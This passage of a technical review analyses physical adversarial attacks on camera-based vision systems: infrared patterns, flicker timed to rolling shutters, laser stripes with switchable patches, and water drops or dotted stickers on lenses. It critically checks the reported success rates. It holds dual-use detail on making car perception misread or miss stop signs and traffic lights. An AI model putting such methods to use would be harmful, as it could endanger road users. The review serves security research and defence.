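This simple search did slightly better than a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and particle swarm optimisation. In untargeted attacks in near-darkness, it fooled the classifier on 90.6% of pictures on average, while random squares did so on 45.4%. But as in the room-lighting experiments, the search had about 123 attempts and the random squares had one. Four independent random attempts would reach 91%. Random squares also hid signs from a detector, YOLOv8, in 67.4% of cases. The search therefore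 matters less for causing an error of any kind than these comparisons suggest. It should matter far more for targeted attacks, because a random pattern will seldom produce one particular label out of 43.

### How ambient light changes the results

The table shows the software results for German signs. The first four columns of percentages are for GTSRB-CNN, the classifier from the projector and shadow experiments. The last column is for YOLOv8, which the researchers trained on a different set of signs.

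| Ambient light | Speed limit read as the lowest | Speed limit read as the highest | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.6% | 99.8% | 73.4% | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
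| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

Targeted attacks on this classifier become much less effective between 3,000 and 5,000 lux. Zimmer and colleagues describe 5,000 lux as a brightly lit outdoor environment, but it is half the 10,000 lux used earlier for an overcast day. LISA-CNN, which recognises American signs, was easier to fool. At 5,000 lux, the attack could still make it read a speed limit sign as the lowest limit in 62.8% of cases and a stop sign as a chosen speed limit in 25.8%. The values for 10 lux are less certain because the colour curves are based on measurements at 100 lux and above.

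Turning a stop sign into a speed limit is harder than turning one speed limit into another, probably because stop signs and speed limits look so different. At 2,000 lux, success also varied between speed limits. A "70" sign became a "20" in 99.3% of cases, and a "60" sign did in 81.3%. That 18-point difference matters to anyone assessing a particular sign, although Zimmer and colleagues call the effect of sign choice minor.

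Hiding a sign from a detector was the easiest goal. The YOLOv8 model's limited accuracy doesn't explain its failures. Its average precision on normal pictures was 64.9%, but a second detector with an average precision of 90.8% also missed every sign at up to 2,000 lux.

Lux is an imperfect measure of the conditions for this attack because it includes only visible light. Sunlight also contains plenty of near-infrared, which a camera without an infrared-blocking filter records across the whole scene. In full sun, about 300 watts of light between 700 and 1,100 nanometres fall on each square metre. If all 12 watts from the lamp reached a 60 cm square sign, they would add 33 watts per square metre, about a ninth of what the sun provides in that range. The real share would be smaller because the lamp turns some of its power into heat and the film blocks much of the light. Some indoor lamps, such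 as white LEDs, emit almost no infrared, so a test at 1,000 lux indoors may be easier for the attacker than one at 1,000 lux outdoors.

### Real signs, distances and angles

In the physical tests, carried out in a basement and a car park, the lamp stood two metres from the sign and the ambient light was about 1,000 lux. The researchers say their lamp produced patterns clearly visible to the camera at up to 1,100 lux. The high success rates at 2,000 and 3,000 lux therefore come only from the simulation. Even so, 1,000 lux is above the limit of about 400 lux that Lovisotto and colleagues gave for their visible-light projector, and a sign in deep shade can receive as little as 1,000 lux during the day.

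To make the patterns robust, the researchers used expectation over transformation, varying perspective, distance, rotation, brightness, alignment and motion blur. They made ten patterns for each goal. The first goal was to make a "100" sign read as "30".

| Test | Lower speed limit | Higher speed limit | Stop sign read as speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still camera, indoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
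| Still camera, outdoors | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Car at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |

The still-camera percentages are based on ten patterns each, so 80% means eight patterns. With so few patterns, even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and the difference between indoors and outdoors could be chance. In another outdoor test, seven of ten patterns caused a "give way" sign to be classified as a "priority road" sign.

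Before adding the film, Zimmer and colleagues checked that the classifier still recognised the sign under plain infrared light, which rules out the lamp alone as the cause of the errors. They did not project random squares onto the real signs, so the physical tests can't show how much optimisation adds to the untargeted and hiding attacks.

They then moved the camera around indoors. The table shows the success rate by the camera's distance along the road and its distance to the side of the sign.

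| Distance along the road | Higher speed limit: 2.5 m / 2 m / 1.5 m to the side | Any wrong label: 2.5 m / 2 m / 1.5 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | not tested / 100% / 100% | not tested / 100% / 100% |
| 5 m | 50% / 100% / 100% | 60% / 100% / 100% |
| 6 m | 100% / 100% / 90% | 90% / 100% / 100% |
| 7 m | 100% / 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% / 80% |
| 8 m | 100% / 100% / 60% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
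| 9 m | 100% / 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

The attack worked at every distance when the camera was in its default position, two metres to the side. Moving the camera half a metre closer to the sign's side of the road reduced the targeted attack's success rate to between 60% and 70% at seven to nine metres. The researchers attribute this to stronger reflections of the lamp on the sign. A car's position within its lane varies, so this sensitivity could matter on a real road.

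The low values at five metres are harder to explain. Zimmer and colleagues attribute them to a slightly steeper angle and a greater distance. But a camera five metres away and 2.5 metres to the side has the same viewing angle, about 27 degrees, as one four metres away and two metres to the side, where every pattern worked. Results were also better at greater distances with the same 2.5-metre sideways offset.

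For the hiding attack, the camera had to start seven metres away because the detector was trained on pictures of distant signs. The attack worked every time at seven and eight metres. At nine metres, it worked 70%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the sideways position.

Nine of ten patterns made for the "lower speed limit" goal also fooled a second camera with a different sensor. Headlights made no significant difference at four to nine metres. At nine metres, European rules limit the headlight illumination on a sign two metres above the ground to about 22 lux, far below 1,000 lux.

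### Tests from a moving car

For the driving tests, the researchers mounted the camera by the rear-view mirror and approached the sign from 30 metres away. The percentages for these tests are the share of video frames in which the attack worked. The 99.4% for the lower speed limit at 10 km/h corresponds to the attack failing in one frame of a 163-frame video. The researchers later tested a defence on 1,158 attacked frames from the moving car. That is an average of about 116 frames for each of the ten driving results, which suggests that each percentage comes from one drive or very few.

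This may explain why the untargeted attack appears to do worse than the targeted ones. An attacker who wants any wrong label could use a pattern that produces a chosen one. The 84.8% and 84.4% therefore reflect the particular signs, patterns and drives more than the difficulty of the goal. The effect of speed is also unclear. Between 10 and 30 km/h, the success rate fell by 12 points for the stop sign but rose by six for the hiding attack.

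For safety, the researchers drove no faster than 30 km/h. At that speed, a car covers the last 30 metres in 3.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the speed on one of the signs they attacked, it would take 1.1 seconds, leaving fewer frames and more motion blur. The tests are good evidence that a pattern can keep working as a car approaches slowly, as in a car park or a residential street, but they don't cover fast roads. In the four tests of wrong labels, the classifier received cropped pictures of the sign, so only the hiding attack tested whether a detector would find the sign.

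An attacker would also have to make the pattern without direct access to the car's model. Zimmer and colleagues say this is possible because patterns made for one model often work on another. In software tests, patterns made for GTSRB-CNN caused errors in three larger classifiers in 58% to 75% of cases, and patterns made for one detector hid signs from the other in about 93% of cases. However, the classifier transfer tests simulated near-darkness and counted any wrong label as a success. Making an unknown classifier produce a chosen label is harder, and the researchers report no success rate for it.

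A printed film also holds only one pattern. Kühr's more recent attack uses a persistence-of-vision display, which flashes moving lights so quickly that they merge into a picture. The attacker can change the picture without printing a new film.

### Which cars lack an infrared-cut filter?

Zimmer and colleagues state that most modern vehicles often have no infrared filter, and they give the Tesla Model 3 as an example. In their conference slides, they list the missing filter among the conditions the attacker is assumed to know about. Their experiments do not test whether production cars lack the filter, because they chose cameras that register infrared and did not use any production car's recognition system.

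The best evidence for a particular car comes from Wang and colleagues, whose lamps affected a real Model 3. This shows that at least one of the car's cameras registered enough near-infrared to have an effect. Sato and colleagues cite this work when they discuss driving cameras without filters, as do Zimmer and colleagues. Three studies that seem to support one another therefore rely heavily on tests of a single model from 2021 or earlier. Cameras in newer cars may differ.

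The evidence for other manufacturers is weaker. Zimmer and colleagues say that Mobileye and Mercedes systems remain sensitive to near-infrared, but report no measurements of them. They also cite two patents, from 2011 and 2018, that discuss infrared-sensitive cameras, but a patent doesn't show that any car on the road uses the design. They describe a camera module from e-con Systems as having no filter, which is better evidence that such parts are on sale but doesn't show how many cars contain them.

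The researchers also point to new sensor designs that keep colours accurate by day and still register infrared at night. If such sensors suppress infrared by day as well as a filter does, they would weaken the attack in daylight, so they do not clearly support the researchers' case. The reasons for leaving filters out, mainly that they add cost and worsen vision at night, make the practice plausible but do not show how common it is.

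Zimmer and colleagues notified Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi of their findings. The paper does not include the companies' responses but refers readers to a project website for them. The notifications alone do not show that any of these companies accepted the findings or sells cameras without a filter.

The assumption that a camera has no infrared filter is much safer for surveillance cameras in night mode, which remove their filters by design, than for car cameras. Researchers could test it for each car model by shining a weak infrared lamp at a parked car's cameras and examining the recorded pictures. Until someone does this for a range of current cars, the success rates show only what can happen to a camera without a filter, and the share of cars at risk remains unknown.

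## Light timed to the sensor's readout

An infrared-cut filter blocks near-infrared light, but it lets through visible light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record this flicker as stripes because they don't expose the whole picture at once.

### How a flickering lamp leaves stripes

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter. The sensor starts exposing the top row of pixels, then the next row some microseconds later, and so on to the bottom. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) explains that cheap sensors work this way because they have no memory to hold a whole picture until it can be read. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the stripes don't form. The stripes can also appear by accident, especially under dimmed LED lamps, which switch on and off rapidly.

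Suppose a sensor reads its 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, and a 500-hertz lamp is on for one millisecond and off for the next. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of human perception at 50 to 90 hertz, so a person would see steady light. But the lamp completes ten cycles while the sensor reads its rows, so the picture shows ten pairs of light and dark bands, each pair 100 rows tall.

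The stripes are sharp only if each row's exposure is short. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, model the lamp's effect on row $y$ as

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y+s)\,ds$$

where $t_y$ is the moment the row's exposure starts, $t_e$ is the exposure time and $f(t_y+s)$ is the lamp's output, between 0 and 1, at a time $s$ into the exposure. Each row records an average, and a longer exposure averages over more of the lamp's cycle. For the 500-hertz lamp, the formula gives these shares of full lamp brightness:

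| Exposure of each row | Darkest row | Brightest row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0% | 100% |
| 1 ms | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 ms | 33% | 67% |
| 2 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 3 ms | 33% | 67% |
| 5 ms | 40% | 60% |

At an exposure of one millisecond, the brightest and darkest levels are unchanged, but the brightness rises and falls gradually between them. At two milliseconds, every row receives exactly one full cycle of the lamp, so the stripes vanish. They return at longer exposures but are much weaker. With a lamp that flickered more slowly, the stripes would keep their contrast at longer exposures, but they would be fewer and taller.

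The stripes also tend to drift. A camera that takes 30 frames a second starts a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, and in that time the lamp completes sixteen and two-thirds cycles. Each frame therefore starts at a different point in the lamp's cycle from the one before, and the stripes shift by a third of a cycle. They stay still only if the lamp's frequency is a whole multiple of the frame rate.

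### A coffee mug labelled "perfume"

Sayles and colleagues replaced the regular flicker with a signal designed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They photographed the object twice, once in the room's own light and once with coloured LEDs also fully on. Subtracting the first picture from the second gives the LEDs' contribution, $I_{\text{sig}}$. The program can then predict the picture under any signal:

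$$I = I_{\text{amb}} + I_{\text{sig}}\, g(y+\delta)$$

Here $I_{\text{amb}}$ is the picture in room light and $\delta$ is the unknown offset between the start of the signal and the start of the frame. The search is white-box and follows the classifier's gradient to solve

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\big[J(M(C(I)), k)\big]$$

where $M$ is the classifier, $k$ the chosen label and $J$ the loss, which is low when the classifier gives that label. $T$ stands for changes of view and lighting, and $C$ for errors in colour. This is expectation over transformation with the offset as one more random change. There is no penalty for a strong disturbance, since people can't see the flicker anyway.

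The lamp can only produce translucent coloured bands across the full width of the picture, so there are many labels it cannot induce. The researchers first ran a short untargeted search to see which labels the stripes favoured, then chose their targets from those. Even among these, success varied widely in simulation. The classifier labelled a mug "perfume" in 99% of cases and "pill bottle" in 23%, and a football "thimble" in 10%. The physical results are for favourable targets, so they are a poor guide to success with an arbitrary target.

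For the physical tests, the researchers lit a real mug with a pair of LEDs and photographed it with a Samsung Galaxy S7. At exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, about 94% of attacks produced the chosen label. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. When the researchers also varied the camera's angle and distance, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of pictures at 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750. Without the signal, it recognised the mug in every picture. The researchers report no test with random stripes, so these figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the signal's design.

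The researchers varied the strength of the LEDs relative to the room's light, and the attack worked better as the LEDs' share grew. They could not find one signal that worked across a wide range of lighting, so their solution is to prepare separate signals for different light levels and exposures and switch between them. The attacker therefore has to know or estimate both the light level and the exposure.

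Sayles and colleagues expect the attack to be used in dim or controlled indoor light, for example against a smart doorbell. But a camera on automatic exposure uses longer exposures in dim light, and the stripes failed at 4 milliseconds (1/250 of a second). The camera in the SLAP experiment used 9 milliseconds even at 600 lux. If its exposure shortened in proportion to the light, it would reach 1/750 of a second only at about 4,000 lux. Other cameras may manage shorter exposures indoors, with a wider aperture or a more sensitive sensor. The mug tests don't show whether automatic exposure would be short enough, because the researchers set the exposure themselves.

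### Holding the stripes on a road sign

A moving car makes the attack harder because the sign changes position and size in every frame. Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe, which adjusts the lamp's timing to match. A rangefinder by the road measures the car's distance, and the program calculates which rows the sign will occupy and stretches the signal to fit them. In this basic version, the stripes start at an unknown offset, so the attacker can't predict which wrong label will result. A second version detects the start of each frame with a sensor clamped to the power wire of the car's camera. This lets the attacker aim for a chosen label, but someone must first get access to the car to attach the sensor.

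The researchers tested both on a stop sign in daytime under partly cloudy skies. The car drove at about 10 km/h with a camera from the reference design of Apollo, a self-driving platform. The table gives average shares of video frames for signals designed with white-box access.

| Light on the sign | Any wrong label | Most frequent or chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
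| Optimised stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, basic version | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe with sensor on the car | at least 89.5% | 83.2% |

The success rates of 94% and 97% in the study's summary come from its best runs. Random stripes, used as a control, caused almost no errors, so the design of the signal matters. In several earlier experiments, by contrast, random light caused a large part of the errors. The attack misled only the classifier, and the detector still found the sign.

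The attack's success also depends on the sign. In tests with a parked camera, the basic black-box version never fooled the classifier on a "yield" sign. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sign's distinctive inverted triangle shape.

The attack again required a short exposure. In a scale model of the road, the targeted attack worked well at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter and never at 1/250. The camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, so an exposure of 1/250 of a second blends the light of about 133 rows. A 75 cm sign at 20 metres would be only about 150 rows tall in the image. At 1/1000 of a second, the blending covers about 33 rows, which leaves room for several stripes on the sign.

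Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras usually need exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. This is plausible by day, but they cite only a general photography guide and give no exposure measurements from production cars. Brighter surroundings weakened the attack, and the researchers suggest that an attacker would avoid signs in direct sunlight. The attack therefore needs surroundings bright enough for a short exposure but dim enough for the lamp's light to affect the image. Their outdoor tests show that ordinary daylight can meet both conditions, at least when 30 LED units light one sign.

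### Pulses aimed into the lens

Other researchers point a flickering laser straight into the camera, unlike the earlier attacks that shone one on a sign. Köhler and colleagues tested this on seven cameras. They give upper and lower limits for the height of a stripe, which come to roughly

$$N \approx \frac{t_e + t_{\text{on}}}{t_{\text{row}}}$$

where $t_{\text{on}}$ is the length of the laser pulse and $t_{\text{row}}$ the delay between rows. With the 1,000-row sensor, a 0.1-millisecond pulse and a one-millisecond exposure would affect about 55 rows. Even an extremely short pulse would affect 50, so a long exposure prevents fine stripes. With the most effective settings, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors had found, in tests that partly simulated the stripes on driving and surveillance video. The attacker can't see the camera's picture, so the stripes land on random rows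 and can't be directed at one object.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, used a coloured laser stripe to make a recognition system read a red traffic light as green, or the reverse. They report that the attack worked against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, in consecutive frames. Traffic lights suit this attack better than signs because their meaning depends on colour and a laser stripe has only one colour.

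Pulsed light can also disrupt high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which merge several exposures taken in quick succession to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This attack targets the merging and does not rely on row-by-row readout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight cameras with pulses timed so that some exposures received more light than others. On several cameras the merged picture came out darker, even though the attack had added light. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were extremely dark. A home security camera gave its low-visibility response in ten of ten trials, but in none of ten under steady light or under flashes of random frequency, which is good evidence that the timing causes the failure. In a driving system tested while stationary, 23.0% of frames showed severe darkening around a traffic cone.

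### L-HAWK, a printed patch that a laser switches on

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *L-HAWK*, combine a laser stripe with a printed adversarial patch, a 60 cm square attached to a stop sign or standing alone near the road. (They are a different team from the one behind *When Lighting Deceives*.) Detectors respond normally to the patch until a green stripe from the laser covers it in the camera's image. An ordinary adversarial patch affects every car that passes, so somebody is likely to notice, whereas L-HAWK should affect only the car whose camera the laser hits.

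The researchers had to design the patch and the stripe together. Leaving out the terms that make the patch smooth, printable and natural-looking, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(x,\delta,t+\eta) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{benign}}(x,\delta)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the patch, $t$ the stripe and $\eta$ the noise from scattered laser light. The first term is low if the model makes the intended error under the stripe, and the second if it behaves normally without it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two.

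Searching over patch and stripe at once converges poorly, so the program alternates between them. It improves the patch against stripes drawn at random from a range of laser powers, distances, angles and light levels. Then it holds the patch constant and finds the conditions under which that patch works best. The next round draws stripes from a range around those conditions. Without widening the range this way, the average success rate in software was 59.4% instead of 94.4%. The range also matters on a road, where the attacker controls the laser's power but has little control over the other conditions.

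Scattering inside the lens was a major obstacle. Some of the laser light scatters between the glass surfaces and leaves ripples in the picture, which change with the laser's angle. Yan and colleagues had simulated this as ordinary random noise. Liu and colleagues measured it by averaging several frames with the laser on and subtracting the average of frames with it off. They filmed a black background because on a bright one the laser would push pixels to their maximum value and hide part of the effect. The table gives the software results.

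| Method | Hide an object | Create a false object | Change a detector's label | Change a classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the patch only | 10.7% | 0.5% | 14.4% | 35.1% |
| Optimise patch and stripe | 36.9% | 25.1% | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| Also use measured scattering | 97.6% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 85.0% |

Measured scattering brought the larger gain, raising the average from 41.8% to 94.4%. The comparison probably overstates that gain, because the test stripes seem to have contained the same kind of noise that the full method was trained on.

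### What "91.9% at 50 metres" covers

The headline result of the road tests is an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres. The 50 metres are the distance from the laser to the car. The patch was much closer, between 15 metres and one metre ahead, and the car drove at 5 km/h. The percentage averages the hiding and creating attacks, and counts only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, or less than two seconds of a ten-second video. Longer stretches give lower rates. These are averages over three detectors, each with patches made for it:

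| Goal | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a stop sign | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Create a false object | 83.3% | 64.3% | 44.4% |
| Change the label | 68.7% | 51.0% | 34.4% |

Hiding a sign is the only goal that L-HAWK achieved reliably over several seconds. Against one detector, Faster R-CNN, a false object appeared in 25 of the best 50 frames, and still in only 25 of the best 150.

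It is also unclear how much the patch contributes to the hiding result. Liu and colleagues note that green laser light destroys much of the sign's red colour, which could hide the sign without any patch. The low 10.7% in the software test suggests the stripe alone is seldom enough, but they report no road test of the laser on a plain stop sign.

### Hitting a lens on a moving car

In the aiming tests, the lens was 5 millimetres wide and the laser spot was 12 millimetres wide. If the spot is still that size at 50 metres, the beam can be off by only 3.5 millimetres, or about 0.004 degrees, before part of the lens falls outside the spot. The researchers tracked the car by hand, using a telescope.

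| Speed | Aim successful | Sign hidden | False object created | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 98.6% | – | – | – |
| 10 km/h | 92.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 15 km/h | 80.7% | – | – | – |
| 20 km/h | 65.3% | 100% | 76.0% | 61.3% |
| 30 km/h | – | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | – | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that aiming by hand is feasible even at high speed. Their aiming tests don't support this, since they stopped at 20 km/h, where the success rate had already fallen by a third, to 65.3%. That rate also fits poorly with the separate attack results, in which the detector missed the sign in all 75 frames at 20 km/h. A partial hit, which gives a dimmer stripe, may have been enough to hide the sign, or the aim may have been better during the attack drives. The results at 50 km/h come from only 25 frames for each goal, probably from a single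 drive.

Even when the light is aimed well, the attack fails if the stripe misses the patch. The attacker needs to know the camera's frame rate to hold the stripe in place and gets no feedback on where it lands. In software tests where the stripe covered only part of the patch, the average success rate was 42% for creating a false object and 32.1% for changing a classifier's label. A taller stripe would hit the patch more often, but Liu and colleagues warn that it could disrupt detection more widely and make the car switch off its self-driving functions.

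## Water drops on the lens

A mark on a camera's lens, or on the glass in front of it, appears in every frame. Someone who can reach the camera can leave such a mark without having to hit a small lens with a laser from a distance, and rain leaves marks without any attacker. Some researchers have measured how often ordinary drops mislead a classifier, and others have measured how much worse the errors get when a program chooses where the drops go.

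### How a drop bends and blurs part of the picture

Light bends when it enters a drop on a pane of glass and again when it leaves, so a pixel covered by the drop shows a different part of the scene from the one it would normally show. In *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, Hao, You and colleagues (2026) traced these paths to draw realistic drops on street photographs. Near the drop's edge, some light reflects inside the water instead of passing through, which gives real drops a dark rim.

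*Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) compares each drop to a fisheye lens, and *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) to a second lens with varying amounts of blur. The strength of this lens follows from the drop's shape. If the drop is a slice of a sphere of radius $R$, its focal length is roughly

$$f = \frac{R}{n-1} \approx 3R$$

where $n = 1.33$ measures how strongly water bends light. For a radius of one centimetre, the drop brings distant light to a focus about three centimetres behind the glass. A camera 20 centimetres away is well beyond that point, so it sees a small upside-down picture of the scene inside the drop.

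This small picture is also blurred, because a camera that focuses on the road can't focus on nearby glass at the same time. Hao and colleagues imitate this with a disc-shaped blur 7 to 20 pixels wide. They describe the final photograph as

$$O = (1-M)B + R$$

where $B$ is the clean background and $M$ is 1 inside a drop and 0 elsewhere. $R$ now stands for the blurred picture that the drop contributes. The drop replaces whatever was behind it and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.

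Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Raindrop Clarity* that a camera with autofocus may accidentally focus on the drops instead of the background. The background is then blurry, so even objects that no drop covers lose detail. None of the attacks below was tested under this condition.

### Printed dots on a transparent sticker

The first attack of this kind used ink instead of water. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker with a few printed dots over a camera's lens. They wanted every object of one type to get a chosen wrong label, from any angle and against any background, without touching the object.

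A dot smaller than the camera's aperture, the opening behind the lens, can block only part of the light from any distant point, because that light enters across the aperture's whole width. If the aperture is two millimetres wide, a black dot one millimetre wide, close in front of it, covers at most a quarter of the opening and so blocks at most a quarter of the light from any point in the scene. A dot half as wide blocks at most a sixteenth, or about 6%.

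The smaller dot leaves a fainter mark but not a much smaller one, because the mark is as wide as the dot and the aperture combined and so shrinks only from 3 to 2.5 millimetres. If the sticker is five millimetres in front of the aperture and the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the whole picture is less than six millimetres wide at that distance. Even the tiniest dot affects a patch about a third as wide as the picture, so an attacker can't use dots to draw the fine patterns of a digital attack. Li, Schmidt and Kolter also found in practice that printing a smaller dot made it more transparent.

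They modelled each dot as a soft-edged patch of colour blended into the photograph:

$$x'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_{ij})\,x_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the original value of a pixel, $\gamma$ is the dot's colour and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the dot's opacity at that pixel, which is highest at the dot's centre and falls towards its edge. They fitted the model to 50 real printed dots to limit the search to dots that a printer could make and the camera would record.

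The search then looked for patterns of six dots. Li, Schmidt and Kolter report that attacks they could physically produce made the classifier give the chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time. For the physical tests, they filmed objects through real stickers and counted the classifier's answers over 1,000 frames of each video. A success rate of about half is strong for a targeted attack that uses a few faint blobs, and it shows that an attacker does not need fine detail.

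### Real drops between a camera and a screen

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether real water drops could mislead an image classifier. They sprayed small drops on a piece of glass, held it in front of a camera and filmed photographs on a computer screen for five seconds each. The camera and screen stayed still while the researchers moved and turned the glass at random. They counted a success if the classifier misread at least one frame.

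The researchers used three sets of images. NIPS-17 contains everyday objects, TT-100K has 45 types of Chinese road sign, and GTSRB has 43 types of German road sign. The last column of the table covers artificial drops, which the researchers added with a generator.

| Image set | Classifier | Correct on clean images | Misread in at least one frame, real drops | Misread with generated drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
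| NIPS-17 | ResNet50 | 76.1% | 92% | 64.5% |
| TT-100K | ResNet18 | 98.1% | 54% | 72.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 97.5% | 59% | 66.6% |

Some of the errors could matter on a road. The classifier labelled a "no entry" sign as "no left turn" and a "slow down" sign as "road works". Its confidence in the five errors illustrated in the paper ranged from 22.3% to 78.9%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have removed some of them.

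All the results for real drops are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers filmed 100 images from each set. If so, the 54% for Chinese signs is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 63%, and the 59% for German signs with a rate of about 49% to 68%. In that case, the data don't show that German signs are more vulnerable, or that drops can cause an error on more than half of all Chinese signs.

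Liu and colleagues report no control videos filmed through clean, dry glass. Filming a screen changes the colours and can add reflections and fine interference patterns, so some errors might have occurred without any water. ResNet50 also gets about 24% of clean photographs wrong, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they left those out of the video test. Even if all of those were among the failures, about nine in ten of the remaining photographs would still have failed.

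A photograph on a screen is also an unusual target because it stays still while drops pass in front of it from every side. A road sign takes up a small part of a car camera's view, so it may pass behind one drop or none.

### What one failed frame in five seconds measures

The success rates for real drops depend heavily on the length of the videos. If each frame fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ frames fails is

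$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

which gives

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

At 30 frames a second, a five-second video has 150 frames. Liu and colleagues don't state their frame rate, so the 150 is an assumption. For the German signs, $P$ is 0.59 and

$$p = 1 - 0.41^{1/150} \approx 0.006$$

An error in only about 0.6% of frames is therefore enough for a success rate of 59%.

Treating the frames as independent is also an assumption, and a less realistic one. The glass moves smoothly, so a drop that covers an important part of a sign in one frame will usually still cover it in the next. The 150 frames may contain only about ten clearly different arrangements of drops. The table shows the share of frames that must fail in each case.

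| Image set | Reported success rate | Needed with 150 independent frames | Needed with 10 independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-17 | 92% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| TT-100K | 54% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| GTSRB | 59% | 0.6% | 8.5% |

If frames are not assumed to fail independently, the figures for German signs allow a much wider range of frame failure rates, from 0.4% to 59%. The low end applies if each successful video contained one bad frame out of 150, and the high end if every frame in those videos was bad. The published rate would be the same either way, so it cannot be used to tell a brief flicker from a lasting error.

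The raindrop experiment tests whether five seconds of random movement produces an arrangement of drops that fools the classifier, and for many images it does. The 1,000-frame counts for camera stickers instead measure how often the classifier was wrong, as does the road test of the shadow attack, in which the classifier got all 220 frames wrong. The raindrop result is useful for finding a classifier's weak points, and it matters for a device that acts on a single photograph. It is a poor guide to how often a car would misread signs on a wet day, because a longer video would give a higher success rate with the same drops.

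### A generator that learns to draw misleading drops

Liu and colleagues needed many examples to train more resistant classifiers, but filming real drops is slow, so they built AdvRD, a program that adds artificial drops to a clean photograph. It is a type of generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator draws drops, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the result from a real photograph of drops. Both networks trained on 1,119 pairs of photographs taken with and without water on the glass.

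The researchers added a classifier to this arrangement, so that the generator would also learn to cause errors. It minimises

$$L_G = L_{\text{gen}} + 100\,L_z + 100\,L_p + 0.8\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{gen}}$, is low when the discriminator mistakes the drops for real ones. The generator describes each pattern with 64 numbers, $z$, and $L_z$ keeps these close to a standard normal distribution, so numbers drawn at random from it should give plausible drops. $L_p$ adds up the changes to all pixels, which discourages the generator from altering parts of the picture that no drop covers.

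The last term makes the drops misleading:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \lvert L_C(G(x,z),y)-\eta \rvert$$

where $G(x,z)$ is the photograph $x$ with drops added, $y$ is its correct label and $L_C$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives little probability to $y$. The generator doesn't push this loss as high as possible, but towards a fixed value $\eta$. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2. If $L_C$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, this means that the correct label should get a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. With $\eta = 10$, the target would be only 0.005%. Higher values fooled more classifiers but made the drops look less like real ones.

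Once the generator is trained, the attack leaves it unchanged and searches only over the 64 numbers in $z$. An attacker with white-box access starts from up to 25 random points and takes up to ten small steps from each in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. In the black-box version, the attacker draws several random patterns, submits them all and keeps one that causes an error.

In white-box tests on six classifiers, AdvRD succeeded on 88.4% of images on average. The strongest attack that altered individual pixels reached 98.2%. The gap is modest given that AdvRD can only make changes that resemble water.

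In black-box tests, AdvRD fooled classifiers on an average of 56.4% of images and the best pixel attack on 34.7%, but the comparison was uneven because AdvRD tried several patterns on the target itself, whereas the pixel attacks used images made to fool another classifier. With five tries, AdvRD fooled ResNet50 on 51.2% of images. By the formula used for the video frames, each try would need to succeed only about 13% of the time to reach that rate. ResNet50 is also the type of classifier that the generator was trained against, so this result may not carry over to other types.

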